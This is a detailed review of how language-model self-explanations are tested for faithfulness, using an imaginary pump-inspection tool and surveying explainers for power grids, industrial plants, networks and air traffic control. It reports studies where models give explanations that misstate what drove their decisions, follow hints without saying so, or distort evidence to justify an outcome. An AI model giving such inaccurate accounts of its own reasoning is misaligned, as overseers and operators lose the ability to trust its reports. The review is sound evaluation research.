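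Calculating explanations takes much more computation, because every altered input is another request to the model. Teofili and colleagues reduced the number of requests by altering only the fields that the model had ranked highly in its self-explanations under the three prompts. The results were nearly as good as those from a full search. This shortcut makes sense for a system with hundreds of inputs, but it may miss an influential factor that the model never cites. Pump 7 has only five readings, so the tester can change them all.

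In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests on transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, a harder kind of input. The models rated the quality of a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Some were small language models trained for the task, which the researchers explained with SHAP values for each sentence. Others were general-purpose models that listed ten sentences as the most influential. The researchers deleted these sentences one at a time, had the same model rate the transcript again and calculated the average fall in the rating per deletion. For six models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length.

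| Model that gave the rating | Source of the ranking | Fall per ranked sentence | Fall per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | Own list | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own list | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | Own list | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' explanations. The table doesn't establish this, because SHAP and the language models explained different systems, and the largest fall came from a language model's own list. The evidence from swapping the lists is mixed. Deleting the top SHAP sentence often shifted the language models' ratings sharply, which suggests that SHAP had found sentences of general importance. The language models' lists had little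 effect on the small models, but the language models hadn't been asked to explain the small models' decisions.

All the effects are small. Ten deletions lowered Qwen's rating by 0.39 points on average and Mistral's by 0.03. This is partly because successive falls and rises cancel out in the calculation. If five of the listed sentences had raised the rating and five had lowered it equally, the average would be zero even though every sentence mattered. A tester should record the size of each change as well as its direction.

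### What to change, and by how much

A necessity score depends on how far the tester moves the factor. Lowering pump 7's vibration from 7.1 to 7.0 mm/s would probably not change the decision, but lowering it to 1.0 might well reverse it. Pawar and colleagues measured this dependence with Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 in the adviser task. Replacing the first cited factor with a contrasting value gave a necessity score of 0.615, and marking it unknown gave 0.531. On a separate set of cases, a contrasting value gave 0.573 and a similar value gave 0.412.

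The risk task shows why a control matters. When the researchers replaced the first cited risk with a passage from a contrasting category, necessity was 0.706. When they replaced it with another passage expressing the same category of risk, necessity was still 0.311, and it was about as high for the second and third cited risks. Even a one-point change in the rating counted. Much of what looks like necessity may therefore be sensitivity to wording or ordinary variation between runs.

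For the pump, a sensible replacement for the vibration reading is one typical of healthy pumps of the same make. A planner can then use the score to see whether the model would still have called for an inspection if vibration had been normal. Whatever the tester chooses, the report should give the replacement value next to the score.

Removing information creates a different problem, because the model may react to the gap itself. For this reason, Pawar and colleagues preferred real values for their necessity test in the adviser task. In their sufficiency test, however, they marked 17 of a client's 18 fields as unknown, and few real clients would have so many fields missing. A cautious model might choose "inspect now" for any pump with four missing readings, which would make every factor look sufficient. To detect this, the tester can mark all five readings unknown and see how often the model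 still chooses "inspect now".

Deleting sentences from a conversation can also change the meaning of what remains. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it affects general-purpose language models more, because they were trained on coherent text. Random deletions control for part of the effect, but the sentences that matter most may also hold the discussion together. The same question applies to the deletion tests on industrial network traffic in the next section.

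Values that are valid individually can form an impossible combination. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that editing one item in a cancer patient's record can make the record medically inconsistent, so it uses real records that differ from the original in one or two items. A utility could likewise look for another pump whose readings match pump 7's except for vibration. Such a case is realistic, but close matches may be scarce, and when two readings differ, the tester can't tell which one changed the decision. Testers can reasonably use single changes to score factors and similar real cases to check that the conclusions hold.

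### What these tests can establish

Researchers questioned self-explanations well before anyone scored them this way. In 2022, Ye and Durrett reported that explanations generated from a few worked examples were often inconsistent or invented. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted a model's written reasoning to see whether the final answer depended on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that tests like Turpin's become less useful as models improve, because when a hint no longer changes a model's answer, there is no influence for the explanation to disclose.

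Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raised a more basic objection. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the decision, but these tests only edit inputs and compare outputs. Different parts of a model could make the decision and write the explanation, yet still produce matching outputs. In their view, passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, so the tests measure only *self-consistency*, or agreement among a model's outputs.

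They supported the argument by running existing tests on 11 open models, with 100 samples from each of five tasks. The tests disagreed widely. On one task, the share of explanations that passed as faithful for a single Llama 2 model ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak early model, passed 100% of the time on one test and 0% on another, because it seldom changed its answer however the researchers edited the prompt. An unchanged answer counts as faithful when the edit adds a misleading hint, but as unfaithful when the edit removes the reasoning.

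These models are old, but the conflict between the tests does not depend on the models' age. A single "faithfulness score" is almost meaningless unless the report states what the tester changed and which outcome counted as a pass.

Pawar and colleagues avoid the objection by claiming less. They test whether cited factors agree with observable behaviour, and they state that their scores do not recover the model's internal reasoning. This is enough for many purposes. The explanation "The model called for an inspection because of the vibration" implies that a pump with normal vibration would have got a different decision, and a necessity score tests that implication. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection fully applies to claims about the process, such as "I compared the vibration with the manufacturer's limit and then checked the service record". Changing the readings can't show whether this happened,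 so an explanation that only cites factors is easier to test than one that describes how the model weighed them.

Other researchers have tried to examine the decision process more directly. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure calculates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It needs no edited inputs, but they still classify it as a measure of self-consistency. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares explanations with an analysis of the model's internal activity, on classification tasks and on questions that take two steps of reasoning. A utility could try this with an open model on its own server, but providers of hosted models don't normally give customers access to that internal activity.

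Another response is to check these tests on models whose reasons are known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models false information, mainly through the prompt. They might tell one copy of a model that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one is unfaithful for the other. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

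None of the seven tests identified the right explanation significantly more often than chance across all tasks and both models. The most reliable, which rewords a model's written reasoning, beat chance significantly in five of eight comparisons. A test that inserts random words into the input scored 0.000 throughout, but this does not mean it always ranked the wrong explanation higher, because it gives only a pass or a fail and ties counted as failures. Replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with continuous scores helped greatly, raising one test that cuts the reasoning short from 0.030 to 0.752 on the fact-checking task with one of the models. The models did not always adopt the altered facts, and in one of the four tasks a check on those facts succeeded less than half the time.

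The pump test should therefore record more than "inspect now" or "wait". If the model also rates urgency from 0 to 100, the tester can see, for example, that changing the service hours lowers the rating from 90 to 70 even though the decision stays the same. This matters most for cases far from the threshold, where no single change reverses the decision and every factor would score zero if the tester recorded only the decision.

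The length of an explanation can also distort the result. An explanation that names all five readings omits no influential factor, but it doesn't help the planner identify which one mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a correlation-based faithfulness measure was highly sensitive to wordiness and proposed one that accounts for the trade-off between brevity and completeness. A simpler solution is to limit every explanation to the same number of factors, as Pawar and colleagues did. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) also compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention, and looks for patterns in the mismatch. It would be more useful for a utility to know that the model regularly leaves out inlet pressure than to know its average score.

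### Faithfulness ratings from a judge model

Because these tests need many runs, a developer may instead ask another language model whether an explanation is faithful. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of machine-learning predictions from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and similar methods, not from models describing their own decisions. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers also ran a deletion test, which removed the inputs with the largest attributions first and measured the change in output. They then calculated stability scores, which measured how much the attributions stayed the same when the input changed slightly.

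The judge's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of the deletion test, which measures whether removing the important inputs changes the output (rank correlation −0.127). The ratings correlated much more strongly with the stability of the attribution ranking (0.749), but an explanation can be stable without being faithful.

The judge probably didn't detect stability either, since it was shown one explanation at a time. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, which could account for some of the correlation between stability and ratings. The judge's prompt also named the method behind each explanation, so the ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. The judge never ran the decision model on a changed input, so it had little basis for rating faithfulness. Its ratings correlated at 0.693 with those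 of human participants, but this agreement doesn't solve the problem, because the participants couldn't observe how the model behaved on changed inputs either.

### Predicting the next decision

The tests so far look for mismatches between reasons and behaviour. We can also test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. An informative explanation for pump 7 should help a reader guess the decision for a similar pump with lower vibration.

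The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from the prediction experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, mentioned in the first section. It covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models predicted what each would decide in a similar case. The measure of success is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

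gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If planners predicted the imaginary pump model's decisions correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 72% with them, the gain would be 0.12/0.40, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. A gain of 100% is impossible for a model that answers inconsistently, because nobody can predict its answers perfectly. One Qwen model had a gain of 35.6%, and its highest possible gain was 77.8%.

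To test whether this reflects self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Gains had been between about 30% and 36%, and they fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop is evidence that a model's explanation of its own decision contains something another model's explanation does not. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the decision. The explanations probably conveyed mostly how any capable model would sensibly judge the case. A planner may still find that useful, but it will fail when the deployed model decides in an unusual way.

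Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next decision wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Most misleading explanations were less striking than this one. In income prediction, they were more common when education or occupation changed between the cases, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so an average from other fields can't establish that a pump tool's explanations are reliable.

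People may benefit much less than these predictor models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question and the model's answer, then guessed its answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

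The choice of follow-up questions affected the result. Accuracy rose by six points when the questions included extra background facts and fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written them. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. When they gave a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question, some participants abandoned a correct guess.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. Accuracy improved by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 points for a weaker one. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random yes-or-no guesses. Predictor models are therefore a cheap way to screen explanations, but they can't replace planners. A trial with planners should also include a group that answers twice without seeing an explanation, because answering the same question again may itself raise confidence.

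## How explanation tools for grids, plants and networks have been tested

Research groups have published language-model explainers for power grids, industrial plants and communication networks since at least 2024. None of the tools below has gone through the full sequence of tests described so far, and several papers report strong scores for something other than the text an operator would read. The way a tool makes its decisions determines what a tester can check. Some tools use physical equations or fixed rules, others use a trained model with SHAP values, and one uses a language model throughout.

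### Decisions from equations and rules

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes one of the earliest tools, which comes from a US government laboratory. It connects GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program intended for settings such as nuclear plants. PRO-AID checks sensor readings against equations that describe a healthy plant. Each kind of fault breaks a different combination of equations, so the program can identify the fault from which equations fail. GPT-4 then explains the diagnosis and answers questions about it.

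For the demonstration, staff at a liquid-sodium facility added a 10 °C error to one thermocouple. Five equations failed about a minute later, and GPT-4 correctly named the thermocouple and the other sensors involved. In one of the four outputs printed in the paper, a report on a healthy thermocouple, GPT-4 wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent and that their spectral entropy (a measure of how evenly a signal spreads over frequencies) was falling. It correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally, but its stated reasons did not support this, because it had treated the same two signs as evidence of a fault in the other thermocouple. GPT-4 may have relied on PRO-AID's diagnosis, which the demonstration could have tested by repeating the question without the diagnosis in the prompt.

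Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe their report, *eGridGPT*, as the first research on language models for decision-making in grid control rooms. They proposed an assistant that suggests actions, tests them in a grid simulation and leaves the decision to a person. Their preliminary case study instead matched equipment names between the grid model used in live operation and the one used for planning, so it provides no evidence about explanations.

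Both projects have successors. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard that runs on a utility's own premises, but the slides contain no test results. They list obstacles that would also hamper testing, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from researchers. Argonne National Laboratory, which developed the PRO-AID tool, describes GridMind, a group of language-model agents that run grid analyses and explain the results to operators.

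In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) use a language model to explain alarms but give it no influence over when they are raised. Their detector checks an industrial process against fixed rules, for example that opening a valve should increase the flow. It raises an alarm when the worst violation in a window of 30 time steps passes a threshold. GPT-5-mini then receives a numbered list of the broken rules and how long each has been broken, and must cite the rule numbers in its explanation.

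The published numbers measure how well the rules detect attacks. Across five files from HAI, an industrial control dataset, the detector caught 57% of attacks on average and raised 20 false alarms in total. On BATADAL, which represents a water distribution network, it caught 60% and raised 21 false alarms. Kampourakis and colleagues also report that adding GPT-5-mini made almost no difference to detection, but the design guarantees this. They assessed the explanations only qualitatively, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

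Because the explanations cite rule numbers, a short program could apply a stricter check by confirming that each cited rule was broken. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest a similar check as future work. The program couldn't check any interpretation the explainer adds. In the paper's example, GPT-5-mini cites two broken rules and suggests an attack on the integrity of the process, but a stuck valve could break the same rules. A tester could run the explainer on the 21 false alarms and count how often it describes an attack.

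Some of those alarms might have no explanation, because the tool calls GPT-5-mini only when the violation score reaches 0.60 but raises alarms on the water network from about 0.25. This contradicts the paper's design, in which the explanation threshold is never above the alarm threshold.

*AI-Based Decision Systems for Operational Planning and Real-Time Power Grid Management* (Moaidi, 2026) describes a tool that explains redispatch decisions, which change the output of power stations to keep the grid within its limits. An optimiser makes these decisions by searching for the cheapest safe settings. It also produces a *dual variable* for each limit, roughly how much the total cost would fall if that limit were one unit looser. The tool receives these values, along with estimates of how power flows would shift if a generator changed its output or a line failed. One language-model role, the Actor,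 writes the explanation and another, the Critic, reviews it. Two more roles turn the lessons into short rules and add them to the Actor's prompt.

Moaidi's thesis summary describes the resulting explanations as physically consistent, numerically defensible and highly readable, including for grid conditions not used to refine the prompt, but gives no figures. AI4REALNET's *XLLM*, the code that accompanies a conference paper by Moaidi and Bessa, shows how the evaluation works. It uses GPT-5.4 and a 39-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point), and two of its three modes include human feedback. According to the instructions, the test script loads the base prompt, not one of the three refined prompts, so anyone repeating the evaluation should check which prompt they are scoring.

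AI4REALNET is a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring workload and trust.

An optimiser allows an unusually clean test of the stated reasons because the tester can change the problem and solve it again. If an explanation attributes a redispatch to an overloaded line, the tester can loosen that line's limit and see whether the redispatch changes. To check the reasons for rejecting an option, the tester can force the optimiser to use it and compare the cost. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) points out that many optimisation methods for restoring power after an outage give no written reasons for choosing one plan over others.

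### Decisions narrated from attributions

*XRL-LLM* (2026) reports more kinds of test than any other tool here. Its decision model is a control agent trained by trial and error on a simulated 33-bus grid. It reads 33 voltages and the states of four devices, then chooses one of nine actions, such as switching on a capacitor bank to raise the voltage nearby. The agent eliminated 90.5% of voltage violations. Kernel SHAP calculates attributions for the 37 inputs, and GPT-4o-mini receives the three largest attributions, along with the grid's state, the chosen action and background information on the network.

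The attributions themselves may be unstable. The 37 inputs can be known or absent in more than 100 billion combinations, and each SHAP calculation sampled 80 of them. Each calculation also used 15 representative background states chosen by K-Means, the shortcut that changed the leading attributions in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The paper doesn't report whether rerunning SHAP with another seed changes the attributions.

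The most valuable part of the study is a test of the attributions in a grid simulator. The researchers adjusted the load at the chosen bus, which moved its voltage towards normal, and recalculated all 33 voltages before running the agent again. They did not simply overwrite one voltage in the agent's input because the voltages depend on one another, so the result could be an impossible grid. An attribution passed if the agent's action changed. Changes at the three highest-ranked inputs altered the action 66% of the time on average, with the rate rising from 52% under light load to 81% under the heaviest. Under the heaviest load, changes at the top-ranked input alone altered the action 86% of the time.

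However, adjusting the load at one bus also shifts the voltages elsewhere, so the tester can't credit the new action to that bus alone. The study also lacks a control that adjusts low-ranked buses, and on a heavily loaded grid, relief almost anywhere might change the action. A separate run partly fills this gap by comparing attribution methods. Adjusting the inputs chosen by SHAP changed the action 65% of the time, against 53% for LIME and 46% for a gradient-based method, so SHAP seems to find more influential inputs than the other two. None of this tests the written explanation, which could have named a different bus without affecting the score.

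The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate explanations of 30 scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5 and compare the generated text with a plain list of SHAP values and with sentences from a template.

| Average rating | SHAP list | Template | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |

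The accuracy ratings can't be measuring attribution accuracy, because ordinary code fills in the list and the template, yet both scored lower than the generated text. The scoring instructions also covered physical relationships, which the list doesn't mention, and this probably explains the gap. The same model wrote and judged the explanations, which is another weakness.

One of the paper's examples contains the kind of error that such a judge might miss. The model's explanation attributes low voltage at Bus 17 to heavy loading "on the downstream lateral branch" and recommends the capacitor bank at Bus 24. In the standard layout of this test grid, nothing is downstream of Bus 17 because it is the last point on the main line, and Bus 24 is at the end of a separate branch. An engineer with the network diagram would spot the error at once, and a program could check such claims against the list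 of connections.

The researchers also generated five explanations for each of 15 scenarios at each of four temperatures and measured how much the quality ratings varied within a scenario. The standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.08 at 0.3, 0.22 at 0.7 and 0.28 at 1.0. The researchers treat this as a measure of consistency, but two explanations that name different buses as the cause could both be rated 4. Comparing the factors cited in the same 300 texts would measure whether the explanations agree, without any new requests to the model.

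*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* also scores the attributions but does not test the text. Its neural networks detect faults from three currents and three voltages, and predict buildings' energy use. The fidelity scores are nearly perfect, at 1.00 and 0.998, but they only measure how closely the SHAP values add up to the prediction. Swapping the values for vibration and inlet pressure in the imaginary pump's table would not change the fidelity score.

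The stability score, which is more informative, measures how far the SHAP values move after a small change to the input, relative to their size. Fault detection scored 0.998. Building energy scored 0.719, which means the attributions moved by about 28% of their size. A shift that large could easily change which input ranks as the main reason, because the model's two most influential inputs had almost equal average attributions (2.40 and 2.38). A random forest scored 0.982 on the same building data, so the choice of decision model affects how stable the explanations can be.

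The framework includes both scores in the explainer's prompt as measures of reliability. If the explainer repeats "stability 0.998", a reader may assume the number applies to the explainer's text. The framework also prompts the explainer for patterns "visible in the plot", which is risky because the explainer receives no plot.

The paper's commentary contains a direction error. In one case where the network missed a fault, five of the six attributions lowered the fault score, and together they took it from 0.445 to about zero. But the commentary describes them as seeming to point towards a fault. The direction check described earlier for narrated explanations would catch this mistake, whether a person or a language model had made it.

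*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) used human reviewers to compare two prompts for explaining a model's predictions. The decision model, XGBoost, predicts the bit error rate (the share of bits that arrive wrong) for a proposed path through an optical network, and DeepSeek-R1 explains the prediction. The baseline prompt supplied only SHAP values for the 12 inputs. The proposed prompt was more structured and added *interaction values*, which show how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Two senior researchers independently judged explanations of 40 predictions, in random order and without being told which prompt had produced each one.

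| Measure | Baseline prompt | Proposed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Highlights the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two raters judged 40 explanations for each prompt, giving 80 verdicts per prompt. The baseline received 77 "correct" verdicts and the proposed prompt 78, a difference of one. The raters' agreement rates, 93% and 95%, imply that they never both rejected the same explanation. This is a good result for both prompts, but with only 40 explanations each, the true rate of joint rejection could still be as high as 7%.

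The gains in scope and usefulness are larger. They may come from the interaction values, the clearer instructions or both, because Rezaei and colleagues changed the two together. The language model may matter more than either. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier tool for the same task, built on ChatGPT 3.5, that reached only 65% correctness, although it may have been tested with different cases and raters.

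The proposed prompt requires DeepSeek-R1 to check the interaction values and revise its conclusion if an input seems to lower the error rate when engineers would expect the input to raise it. This instruction needs its own test because it could either improve the explanation of a surprising result or lead the model to explain the result away. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that weaker explainers often reversed the direction of an effect in such cases. A random sample of 40 may contain few of these cases, but the reversed-table test described earlier would supply more.

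Both raters specialise in explainable AI for optical networks, so they can already read SHAP charts. Rezaei and colleagues designed the tool for engineers who can't, and those engineers may judge usefulness differently.

### A language model that decides and explains

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o's stated reasons relate to its decisions. The model labelled messages as "normal" or "critical" in Modbus, a protocol that carries readings and commands between industrial devices. It saw each message as a few coded fields, or tokens, such as direction, length, command type and time since the previous message. In a second request, GPT-4o received the message and the label, copied out the tokens that supported the label, and proposed one edit that should reverse it.

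The labels were right 98.4% of the time on one public dataset and 98.2% on another, compared with 97.6% and 99.9% for the best conventional detectors. Tests of the reasons had much more mixed results.

| Test | Share of cases passing |
|---|---|
| Every cited token appears in the message | 100% |
| With only the cited tokens kept, the label stays the same and confidence doesn't fall | 95.64% |
| Same test, but confidence must rise by at least 0.01 | 7.72% |
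| Same test, but confidence must rise by at least 0.02 | 1.68% |
| Removing the cited tokens reverses the label | 73.15% |
| The proposed edit reverses the label | 23.43% |

The first result shows only that GPT-4o copies accurately, since a token can be in the message without having influenced the label.

The figures of 7.72% and 1.68% do not show that the reasons were wrong. To pass, GPT-4o had to become more confident after part of the message was removed, which need not happen even if the cited tokens fully explain the label. For messages labelled normal, the change in confidence ranged from about −0.05 to 0, so none of them could have passed. The 95.64% figure is the useful measure of sufficiency. A control that kept the same number of randomly chosen tokens would make it more informative, because some labels might stay the same when almost any token is removed.

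Removing the cited tokens reversed 95.27% of critical labels but only 44.19% of normal ones. This difference makes sense because a normal message, like the sentences without "John" in Loncour and colleagues' study, has no particular token that marks it as normal. The test also needs a control that removes random tokens. The results apply to the cited tokens as a group and don't show whether each one mattered.

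The proposed edits are the weakest part of the record. An analyst told that a different command would have made a message normal will be misled about three times in four. The changes that models proposed in Teofili and colleagues' experiments worked far more often. Kong and colleagues treat the proposed edits as a sign of how close a message is to the boundary between labels. A deployed tool should probably not show these edits to operators.

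The first request also produces a one-sentence rationale for the operator, which none of these tests examined. The rationale can cite the right token and still give a false reason why the token is suspicious.

Kong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and assumed that identical messages would get identical output. They report no repeated runs to check this assumption, which is unsafe for a hosted model. Repeating Turner and colleagues' design would take 10,800 runs for one model and cost about $5 to $15, at Kong and colleagues' estimate of $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand.

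### Which tests each tool has had

In the table below, "none" means the paper reports no such test. "Not stated" means the answer is unclear from Moaidi's summary and the project's code guide. The table leaves out eGridGPT, whose case study did not involve explanations.

| Tool | Repeated runs | Robustness | Attribution accuracy | Interventions | Working operators as judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
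| Dave and colleagues | None | None | None; four sample outputs | None | None |
| Kampourakis and colleagues | None | None | Qualitative reading of text against broken rules | None | None |
| Moaidi | Not stated | Not stated | Scored, but no figures given | Not stated | Not stated |
| *XRL-LLM* | Five per scenario, comparing only quality ratings | None | None; a language model rated general accuracy | On SHAP values, not on text | None |
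| *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* | On LIME values, without figures | On SHAP values, not on text | None | None | None |
| Rezaei and colleagues | None | None | Two researchers judged whole texts | None | None |
| Kong and colleagues | None | None | No attributions; all cited tokens were in the input | On cited tokens and proposed edits | None |

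## What working operators look for in an explanation

Most of what researchers know about how working operators treat explanations comes from air traffic control, where several teams have shown automated advice to licensed controllers. In nearly all of these studies, the explanations were diagrams, tables or short texts not written by a language model. The results can help a tester predict what operators will want from an explanation and when they will read it, but they are weak evidence of how well operators can judge fluent text that may be wrong.

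### When operators want reasons

Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about a hypothetical advice system. In the scenario, the system had found two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and advised turning one and changing the other's altitude. The interviewers described 11 goals a controller might have at that moment and asked whether each would call for an explanation. The controllers saw no explanations, from a language model or anything else, so their answers are predictions about their own needs.

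| Goal | Answers from the eight controllers |
|---|---|
| Write a report | All eight wanted an explanation |
| Tell a supervisor why the action was the safest | Seven wanted one |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | Six wanted one |
| Learn from the system | Six wanted one |
| Settle a disagreement with the advice | Four wanted one; the others did not or were undecided |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One wanted one, two wanted it on request, five did not |
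| Act on advice they already agreed with | Seven did not want one; one wanted it on request |

Developers often add explanations to win over doubtful users, but one controller pointed out that someone who distrusts a system will also be sceptical of its explanations.

The controllers then ranked the goals by importance. They put checking that the advice was safe first, with a median rank of 1.5 out of 11. They put reports and supervisors last, at 9.25 and 9.5, although these were the goals for which they most wanted explanations. With only eight controllers, the differences between goals were not statistically significant, but the ranking fits their comments that reports are paperwork that does not affect live traffic.

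*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar split between live work and planning. The project, TAPAS, tested two prototypes, neither of which used a language model, in simulations with operational staff from ENAIRE, which manages Spain's air traffic. The first helped flow managers, who plan a day ahead to keep traffic in each sector of airspace within capacity. It proposed delays and altitude limits, and explained them with a decision tree that imitated the decision model. The second proposed solutions to conflicts in live traffic. It showed a table of facts about the conflict and a ranked list of possible instructions, but did not explain how the model had decided.

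The flow managers found the explanations appropriate but too detailed for normal work, and thought the detail would be more useful in training and certification. Controllers handling live conflicts found the table sufficient. They often had very little time, and most thought more information would not have improved on their own experience. Users appreciated explanations during training, but seldom went back to them once they understood the system's approach. Flow managers also said that they already trust a program that assigns delays without giving reasons, because it works.

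A maintenance planner at the imaginary water utility probably has more in common with a flow manager than with a controller, because a forecast of pump failure usually leaves hours or days to act. Even with that time, the planner may read explanations carefully for the first few weeks and then stop, which a one-afternoon trial would not detect.

### Written records and consistency

An explanation on a screen may have one reader and disappear when the alarm clears. Once it goes into a report, a supervisor or an accident investigator may read it months later and compare it with other records. Consistency then matters more, especially if the tool writes a new explanation each time someone opens the case. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the probabilities were 0.60 for "vibration" and 0.40 for "heat", there would be a 48% chance that the report gave a different main reason from the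 one the planner had read. An investigator might conclude that the planner had misread the screen.

Saving the text that the planner saw and copying it into the report solves that problem, but it doesn't help with comparisons between cases, which six of the eight controllers wanted to make. Suppose pump 8 has the same attributions as pump 7. If the explainer varies as it did in the earlier ten-run example, the explanations for the two pumps will cite different third factors about 34% of the time. A planner comparing them would then look for a difference between the pumps that doesn't exist.

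Reports carry another risk, because some controllers want AI to help justify their decisions after the event. Two of those Fennedy and colleagues interviewed liked the idea that AI could word a report to protect them. Others wanted it to show why their choice had been the safer one, or to cite regulations in support. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that explainers sometimes distort the evidence to make an outcome look reasonable, and a request to defend an action could encourage the same fault. A utility should therefore keep the explanation the planner read before acting separate from any account a language model helps write afterwards.

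### When controllers preferred no explanation

The ARTIMATION project compared advice with and without explanations. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 21 people: 11 experts (seven instructors and four former controllers) and 10 students at the end of their training. The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section and a later paper give 11 and 10. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters possible solutions and keeps mostly the best, and the experiment did not use a language model.

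Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading up to a conflict and then studied the advice for up to a minute on one of three displays:

- a "black box", which showed the recommended routes and instructions and nothing else;
- a heat map, which added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict;
- a storyboard, which showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

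They then drew the solution that they would use themselves.

All 11 experts preferred the black box. Six students said they would like to use the black box in future, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The experts found the black box easier to understand and quicker to act on. Some participants warned that the heat map could cover important information on the radar screen, and that the storyboard could hold a controller's attention for too long.

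The extra information did not make the experts feel that they understood the advice better. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of how the advice was produced at 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, though these differences were not significant. The black box may have benefited from looking most like the tools controllers already use. The experiment also covered one conflict at a time, whereas a working controller has to watch a whole sector, which would probably make a slow display even less welcome.

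In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) analysed brain recordings from the same project, comparing only the black box and the heat map. They estimated mental workload from two rhythms in the participants' brain activity, one of which tends to rise with effort while the other falls. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if the displays had equal effects). A second brain measure, intended to capture acceptance, showed no significant difference (p = 0.070). Lower workload is good if the heat map made the solution easier to grasp but bad if people were checking the solution less, and the brain signals cannot distinguish between the two.

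The questionnaire results conflict, so they don't show whether controllers would rather use the heat map or the black box. Cartocci and colleagues combined answers to two questions, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface, and report that participants were more willing to use the heat map (p = 0.048). Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions and found that the black box scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033). The interviews are clearer, since both papers report that the experts favoured the black box.

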